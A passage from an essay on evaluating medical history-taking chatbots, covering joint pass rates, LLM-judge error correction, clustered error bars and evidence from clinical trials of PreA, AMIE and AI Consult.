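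A patient needs turns that meet all six constraints. Lim and colleagues report the FCSR and the TCSR but not the share of turns that meet all six, and those two rates only put limits on that share.

Call the FCSR $F$, the TCSR $T$ and the joint rate $B$. A turn that passes both tests passes each of them, so $B$ can't be higher than $F$ or $T$. For the lower limit, note that a share $1-F$ of turns fails on format and a share $1-T$ fails on utility. If no turn fails on both, the two shares add up, which leaves $1-(1-F)-(1-T) = F+T-1$. Any overlap between the failures leaves more passing turns. Therefore

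$$\max(0,\,F+T-1) \;\le\; B \;\le\; \min(F,\,T).$$

| Model and training | FCSR | TCSR | Joint rate is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, none | 0.361 | 0.872 | 0.233 and 0.361 |
| Gemma 3 4B, skewed 8,000 | 0.966 | 0.811 | 0.777 and 0.811 |
| Gemma 3 4B, uniform | 0.967 | 0.891 | 0.858 and 0.891 |
| Gemma 3 27B, none | 0.863 | 0.884 | 0.747 and 0.863 |
| Gemma 3 27B, skewed 1,000 | 0.963 | 0.853 | 0.816 and 0.853 |
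| GPT-4.1-mini, none | 0.906 | 0.880 | 0.786 and 0.880 |

For Gemma 3 4B, the three ranges don't overlap, so uniform training gave the most fully acceptable turns no matter how the failures were distributed. For Gemma 3 27B, training on skewed data could have raised the share of fully acceptable turns by 10.6 points or lowered it by 4.7. The rates also don't show whether Gemma 3 4B with uniform training beats GPT-4.1-mini.

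Every turn already has both kinds of verdict, so the evaluator can find the exact figure by counting the turns that pass all five checkers and the judge.

The effect of overlap can be large. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, tested 20 models on prompts whose instructions, source text and required reply could each be in a different language. They scored meaning, language and explicit constraints separately, then multiplied the three verdicts. On average, the models passed on meaning 89.3% of the time, on language 90.5% and on constraints 88.0%, but they passed on all three only 74.5% of the time.

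Two of their models make the case for a joint rate better than any invented example:

| Model | Meaning | Language | Constraints | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.5% | 90.6% | 79.5% | 67.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.0% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 68.1% |

Haiku did better than MiniMax on each of the three tests, and its average is eight points higher. But the two models tied on the share of replies that passed all three, because MiniMax's failures were mostly in the same replies and Haiku's were spread out.

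The joint rate shouldn't replace the separate ones. Zhan and colleagues found almost the same joint rate for extracting the final version of a changed detail (72.8%) as for describing an update (72.2%). When the models failed the first task, they mostly broke the output rules, while in the second they got the meaning wrong more often, so a developer would need a different remedy for each. Readers can use $F$, $T$ and $B$ to work out how often each kind of failure occurs. A fraction $F-B$ of the turns fail only on utility, $T-B$ fail only on format, and $1-F-T+B$ fail on both.

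### When a format failure spoils the task score

A task score can also reflect format failures. Many evaluations use a program to extract the answer from a reply, and if the program can't find one, the evaluator has to decide how to score the reply.

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu et al., 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text, such as patient records. It replaced each invalid answer with a random label in tasks with a fixed set of labels, and left the answer empty in other tasks, such as summarising a record. It also measured each model's share of valid answers, which was lower for several of the smaller and medical models.

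The random labels earn some credit by luck. Suppose a share $v$ of a model's answers is valid, a share $a$ of those is right, and the task has $k$ labels. The expected score is

$$v\,a + \frac{1-v}{k}.$$

If 60% of a model's answers are valid and 90% of those are right, the model scores 54% when invalid answers count as wrong. If invalid answers are instead scored as random guesses, it scores 74% on a task with two labels and 58% on a task with ten. Under that rule, a model that never gave a valid answer would still get about 50% on the two-label task.

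This makes some of the medical results hard to interpret. Five worked examples in the prompt raised the overall score of Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, from 14.2 to 33.1, but raised DeepSeek-R1's only from 44.2 to 51.4. The examples show both the task and the required format, so the medical model may have improved at the task, at writing answers the program could read, or both. Comparing its share of valid answers with and without the examples would help separate these explanations.

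Do and colleagues correct a score by dividing it by the share of well-formatted replies. This gives no credit for luck, but it is valid only if badly formatted replies are right as often as well-formatted ones. Their condition for reliability amounts to having enough well-formatted replies. With 200 replies, accuracy near 50% and a margin of error of five points, about two thirds have to be well formatted. By this test, 78.3% of their estimates were reliable. But a larger sample can't make up for a false assumption about the badly formatted replies.

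The pre-consultation results show how much this could matter, because the TCSR also covers badly formatted turns. The correction would estimate the chatbot's TCSR as $B/F$. For Gemma 3 4B before training, this estimate could be anywhere from 65% to 100%, while the reported TCSR was 87%. After uniform training, the range is only 89% to 92%, and the reported TCSR was 89%. The correction is therefore safest when nearly all replies are well formatted and little needs correcting.

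It also measures something different from the joint rate. A developer who plans to enforce the YAML with a decoder might want to know how useful the questions would be without format failures. The joint rate is more relevant to the current chatbot, because a useful question doesn't help the patient if the app can't display it.

Judges produce unreadable output as well. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), a study of how models assess answers in different languages, counts malformed verdicts as "incorrect" and calls this "a policy decision". Malformed verdicts and middling scores, which it also counts as incorrect, together made up 6.3% of verdicts on one dataset and 1.9% on another. The study also reports its results without them, which is an easy way to check whether counting them as incorrect affects the findings.

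### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of good turns that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of bad turns that it fails. If the true share of good turns is $\theta$, the judge passes

$$\text{observed rate} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

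$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language model judges, using human labels on some of the outputs to estimate the two error rates.

The error rates of the pre-consultation judge are unknown, so suppose that its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity 0.80. Gemma 3 4B had a TCSR of 0.824 after training on 1,000 skewed consultations and 0.891 after uniform training. The corrected rates are 0.832 and 0.921:

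$$\frac{0.824+0.80-1}{0.75} = 0.832, \qquad \frac{0.891+0.80-1}{0.75} = 0.921.$$

The gap grows from 6.7 points to 8.9 because the judge's errors had shrunk it to three quarters of its true size. This judge scores a chatbot too low if its true rate is above 80% and too high if it is below. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the second rate would be 0.987.

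#### How much the correction costs in precision

The labels that measure the judge's errors are themselves a limited sample. If physicians label $m_1$ good turns and $m_0$ bad ones, and the judge scores $n$ other turns and passes a share $p$, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}\,(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}\,(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}{(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)^2}.$$

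Suppose the judge scored 1,000 turns after uniform training, and physicians labelled 204 good turns and 36 bad ones. The 95% margin of error for the corrected rate is 4.7 points, compared with 1.9 for the uncorrected rate. The narrower margin is misleading because it leaves out the judge's errors.

Those 240 labels would give a more precise estimate without the judge. If they came from a random sample of this chatbot's turns, the physicians' own pass rate would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Lee and colleagues also found that none of seven judges would have given a more precise estimate than the human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. However, GPT-4.1-mini, the pre-consultation judge, was accurate enough to do so on an easier benchmark.

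The judge becomes worthwhile if one set of labels can correct the scores of many chatbots, which works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on all of them.

### When the judge errs more on one chatbot

When a judge does better than chance and has the same error rates for two chatbots, its errors shrink the gap between their scores but don't change their order. If the error rates differ between the chatbots, the order can reverse.

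Take two chatbots with true rates of 88% and 85%, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 for both. The weaker chatbot rewords its repeated questions cleverly, so the judge's specificity is 0.80 on the stronger one but only 0.50 on the weaker one. The observed rates are

$$0.88 \times 0.95 + 0.12 \times 0.20 = 0.860, \qquad 0.85 \times 0.95 + 0.15 \times 0.50 = 0.883.$$

The weaker chatbot now seems about two points better. If the developer measures the judge's errors only on the stronger chatbot and uses them to correct both scores, the scores become 88% and 91%, which makes the wrong ranking look more convincing.

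Fiedler (2026) found this with real models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges scored Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen2.5 7B's answers to exam questions whose correct answers were known. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points. The shared correction uses one set of error rates for both models. The last method, PPI++, uses separate labels for each model. It starts from the model's true score on the labelled answers, then adjusts it according to whether the judge rates the other answers higher or lower than the labelled ones.

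| Subject and judge | True lead | Uncorrected | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In biology, the uncorrected scores put the wrong model first, and the shared correction made this worse. Both 95% intervals for the difference between the models excluded zero. The judge, Mistral Large, had a sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect judge) of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++ put the right model first but overstated its lead.

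Fiedler recommends measuring this quantity separately for each model before sharing labels between them, but passing that check isn't enough when two models are nearly tied. In mathematics, the difference between the two models was small enough to be chance, yet applying the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead.

Lee and colleagues show that the basic method behind PPI++ can be biased if the share of good outputs differs between the labelled set and the rest, which could happen if physicians labelled mostly late turns. The older correction avoids this bias as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. For comparing chatbots, a random sample of turns from each version seems safer, though it requires more labels.

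The most likely bias in Lim and colleagues' comparison would make the published benefit of uniform training smaller than the true one. The models trained on skewed data repeat themselves more, so if the judge misses reworded repeats, it passes too many of their turns.

### Error bars for turns from the same consultation

The margins above are calculated as if every turn were a separate piece of evidence, but turns in one consultation share a patient and a history. If the chatbot misunderstands an early answer, several later questions may be useless for the same reason. The tenth such question is weaker evidence about the chatbot than a useless question to a new patient would be.

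If ten consultations of ten turns each produce 90 passes out of 100, the usual formula gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/100} = 0.03$, or 3 percentage points, however the fails are distributed. But if all ten fails come from one patient, the evidence is really nine consultations that passed every turn and one that failed every turn.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for a *clustered* standard error, which takes this into account. With $s_{i,c}$ for the verdict on turn $i$ of consultation $c$, $\bar{s}$ for the overall pass rate and $n$ for the number of turns,

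$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})}.$$

For each pair of turns from the same consultation, the added term multiplies the two turns' deviations. It is positive when good turns occur together and bad turns occur together. In the example with all ten fails in one consultation, the standard error rises from 3 points to 9.5.

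A simpler formula is enough for planning. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, quotes the statistician Kish's formula for the *design effect*, $1+\rho(\bar{n}-1)$, where $\bar{n}$ is the average number of turns per consultation and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts in the same consultation. With ten turns per consultation and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. A thousand turns are then equivalent to about 526 independent ones, and the margin of error for an observed TCSR of 0.891 grows from 1.9 points to 2.7, before allowing for the judge's errors.

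The clustered formula is unreliable with few consultations. If the ten fails in the example were spread evenly, one per consultation, it would give an absurd standard error of zero. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. Lim and colleagues' 100 simulated patients exceed that minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also shows that clustered intervals fail on small samples, and gets better results from a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own pass rate.

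To compare two chatbots, a developer can use a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, resamples whole clusters instead of single observations. For two chatbots that questioned the same 100 patients, the steps are:

1. Draw 100 patients at random from the 100, allowing repeats.
2. Take every turn of both chatbots' consultations with each patient drawn.
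3. Calculate the joint rate for each chatbot, and the difference.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Each repetition should keep both consultations with the same patient together, because a difficult patient lowers both scores and much of that effect cancels out in the difference. If the developer also corrects for the judge's errors, each repetition should redraw the turns that physicians labelled, again by whole consultations, and recalculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The interval then covers uncertainty about both the judge and the patients.

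It still describes only simulated patients like these 100. Real patients may answer differently from o4-mini, and resampling can't show how much that would change the scores.

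## Evidence from clinics and patient trials

Lim and colleagues calculated their scores from simulated consultations, but they also saw format inertia with a real patient in VDoc, the Korean service where they used the chatbot. The patient had complex symptoms, and the consultation lasted 15 turns. After turn 8, the chatbot began asking variations of earlier questions about when the symptoms started and where the pain was, although the patient had already answered them fully.

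One case shows that the failure can happen outside a simulation, but not how often. Lim and colleagues don't report how many VDoc consultations they looked at or how they found this one. Developers have little reason to invent a fault in their own product, but this one supports the paper's argument, so Lim and colleagues may have picked an unusually clear example. The consultation was longer than any in their training data, though the repetition started well before the twelfth turn. They say that repeated questions frustrate patients and lead them to abandon consultations, but they give no figures for either and don't say whether the doctor ended up with a worse history.

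### Chatbots that take a history before the visit

A much larger study tested PreA, a chatbot that questions patients before they see a hospital specialist. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. They analysed data from 2,069 participants, mostly patients but also some carers, in three groups: one used PreA alone, one used it with help from staff, and one went straight to the specialist. PreA asked roughly nine rounds of questions, then wrote a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report just before the consultation.

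| Average | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation with the specialist | 3.14 min | 4.41 min |
| Specialist's time reading the report | 0.25 min (both PreA groups) | 0.07 min |
| Patient's time with the chatbot | 3.51 min | – |
| Specialist's rating of the report, out of 5 | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patient's rating of ease of communication, out of 5 | 3.99 | 3.44 |

Help from staff made no significant difference to any of the main results. The published time saving is 28.7%, but it falls to about 24% when the time specialists spent reading is included. Patients spent longer overall answering questions, about 6.7 minutes instead of 4.4.

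The ratings are harder to interpret. Without PreA, the specialist's report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any history would have scored better. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which could have affected how they rated the visit. The trial's outcomes did not include whether the diagnosis was right or the patient recovered.

Tao and colleagues checked whether PreA changed what specialists wrote. They trained a program to tell the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who hadn't, and it did about as well as guessing. They take this as evidence that specialists weren't simply copying the chatbot's conclusions, but the result also gives no sign that the extra information changed anyone's diagnosis or treatment. With only about 300 notes per group, many partly blank, they could have missed a real change.

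*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE with 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Patients typed their answers up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched by video call. The physicians never had to stop a conversation, but they interjected three times, once to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming.

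Physicians who later read the conversations rated nearly all of them favourably. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to see a clinician, and its first suggestion was right for 55. But every patient used AMIE, so the study can't show whether it improved their care. AMIE's accuracy may also be somewhat overstated, because clinicians diagnosed 52 patients without a confirming test and may have read AMIE's list first. AMIE did slightly better on these patients, perhaps because their cases were easier.

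Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's uncertainty about the diagnosis fell by a similar amount over the conversation whether its final list of diagnoses was right or wrong. If an evaluator used AMIE's own probabilities to score its questions by expected information gain, the questions would score about as well in consultations that ended in a mistake as in those that ended correctly.

Smaller studies mostly assess the patient histories themselves. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) reviews several. In a small, non-randomised study at a spine clinic, a chatbot's histories were more complete on an 18-item list. In a children's emergency department, 31 patients or carers gave their histories to ChatGPT-4 while they waited. Physicians rated the summaries well but found that they lacked details of earlier visits, and nobody used them to make decisions.

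### AI that checks the clinician's notes

The best evidence on patients' health comes from AI Consult, a tool that the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health uses. It reads the clinician's notes during the visit, rather than questioning patients, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to open a red alert before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult, a tool that runs on an OpenAI model, over 39,849 visits. The researchers came mainly from Penda and OpenAI. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 32% fewer history-taking errors, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference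 that could be due to chance.

Reviewers who see only the notes can't always distinguish better care from better note-taking. If an alert prompts a clinician to write down something the patient has already said, reviewers will count one fewer error even though the patient's treatment hasn't changed. The measured benefit also depended on the reviewer. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, considerably larger than the reduction the physicians found.

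A randomised trial followed. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The trial is unusual in reporting ratings of the tool's output, the clinicians' response and the patients' outcomes together:

- Experts rated 91.8% of 1,000 red-alert outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate.
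- Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought that 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice were unjustified.
- In a separate review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the notes contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool.
- Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it.

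The last result looks slightly unfavourable, but it doesn't account for some clinics contributing far more patients to one group than to the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't establish a benefit or rule out a modest one. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a small effect hard to detect. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

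A tool can produce a result like this and still help particular people a great deal. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Kenyan clinician who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. This is a single example, like the VDoc case.

Clinicians using an earlier version of the tool also often did not act on good advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and found that 99% of the outputs agreed with local guidelines, but clinicians changed nothing in response in 62% of visits. Nor did clinicians reliably filter out bad advice. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 outputs, and 67 of those made it at least partly into the final notes, though follow-up found no patient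 who had come to harm.

### Real patients and simulated ones

In Lim and colleagues' evaluation, the simulated patient is about as cooperative as a patient can be. The model playing the man with the cough has the name of his disease and instructions to answer faithfully. A real patient may not remember when the cough began, may be embarrassed, or may choose the closest option when none is true.

The difference can be large. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search. They also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots' underlying models, and to simulated users who consulted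 the same chatbots.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than those without one, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition.

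Information was lost in both directions between the people and the chatbots. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out part of what the model needed, and only seven of those people added symptoms later. The chatbots still named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but the people then listed one only about half as often. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

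Simulated users scored higher than real people, and how well they identified conditions in a given scenario had no detectable relationship to how well real people did. They also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did. Running more simulations would have reduced the random error in these results but not the bias.

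These participants weren't ill, and the three models date from 2024. They also had to decide what to tell the chatbot, whereas a pre-consultation chatbot asks questions. Asking should recover some of what people leave out, but it won't help if the chatbot asks about the wrong problem. Two of the 114 people who started a chat with AMIE wanted to discuss something other than the reason recorded for their appointment. Sorin and Klang cite a study of 6,722 emergency patients in which the patient's and the physician's descriptions of the main complaint disagreed in 32.6% of cases.

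Less reliable answers also make it sensible to repeat some questions. Suppose a patient says in turn 4 that the cough began two months ago, and in turn 9 that it began after a cold last week. It now makes sense to ask again when the cough started, because it may have got worse last week or the first answer may have been a mistake. A patient model that always answers consistently gives the chatbot no such reason to ask again. An evaluation that uses such patients therefore can't distinguish a chatbot that recognizes when to repeat a question from one that never repeats any, and a judge that defines "new information" too simply might fail the chatbot that asks again.

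### How scores and outcomes can move separately

The clinical utility score rates only the question. For the question to do any good, the patient has to answer it accurately, the answer has to reach the summary, and a clinician has to read the summary and act differently because of it. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians in the AMIE study completed, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment, so better questions couldn't have helped them prepare for those visits.

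Outcomes can also improve for reasons unrelated to the questions.

| Outcome | Why it might improve with the same questions | Why better questions might not improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation time | The summary is easier to scan | The answers reveal a second problem, which takes time to discuss |
| Physicians' ratings | The report is clearer, or the alternative is nearly blank | Physicians don't have time to read it |
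| Diagnostic errors | The report suggests diagnoses as well as giving the history | The doctor would have asked the same questions anyway |
| Patients' choices | The final advice is easier to understand | Patients misread it or don't follow it |
| Recovery | The clinic provides better treatment | The illness would have cleared up by itself |

Consultation time is the outcome most likely to mislead, because a shorter visit isn't always better. A visit may run longer because the chatbot uncovered a serious symptom, or shorter because the doctor trusted an incomplete summary.

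A score based only on completed turns would miss slow replies and system failures, even if every turn passed its format checks. Both problems occurred in the AMIE study. Halfway through, replies became so slow that the researchers switched to a faster model. System failures also prevented five of the 114 people who started from finishing.

The studies of PreA, AMIE and AI Consult all report expert ratings of the system's output and results from a clinic, but none scored individual questions for format and clinical utility as Lim and colleagues did. Each also compared at most one version of the system with no system, so the results can't show whether a higher-scoring version would have helped more. Before their trial, Tao and colleagues tried fine-tuning PreA on recordings of local consultations. Experts' ratings of its history-taking with simulated patients fell from 4.56 to 3.86 out of 5,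 partly because it had picked up the doctors' habit of skipping questions. Only the better version was used in the hospitals, so it is unknown whether the 0.7-point difference would have mattered to specialists.

Lim and colleagues' models would suit the missing experiment. With skewed and uniform training, Gemma 3 4B had almost the same format score but clearly different utility scores, so a service could randomly assign real patients to one version or the other. Sorin and Klang propose a suitable outcome, which is the share of patients whose main concern the summary omits or describes wrongly, judged against what the patients said beforehand they wanted to discuss. If that share were 20% with one version and 15% with the other, a trial would need about 900 patients per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The PreA trial recruited more than 2,000 patients in under three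 months.
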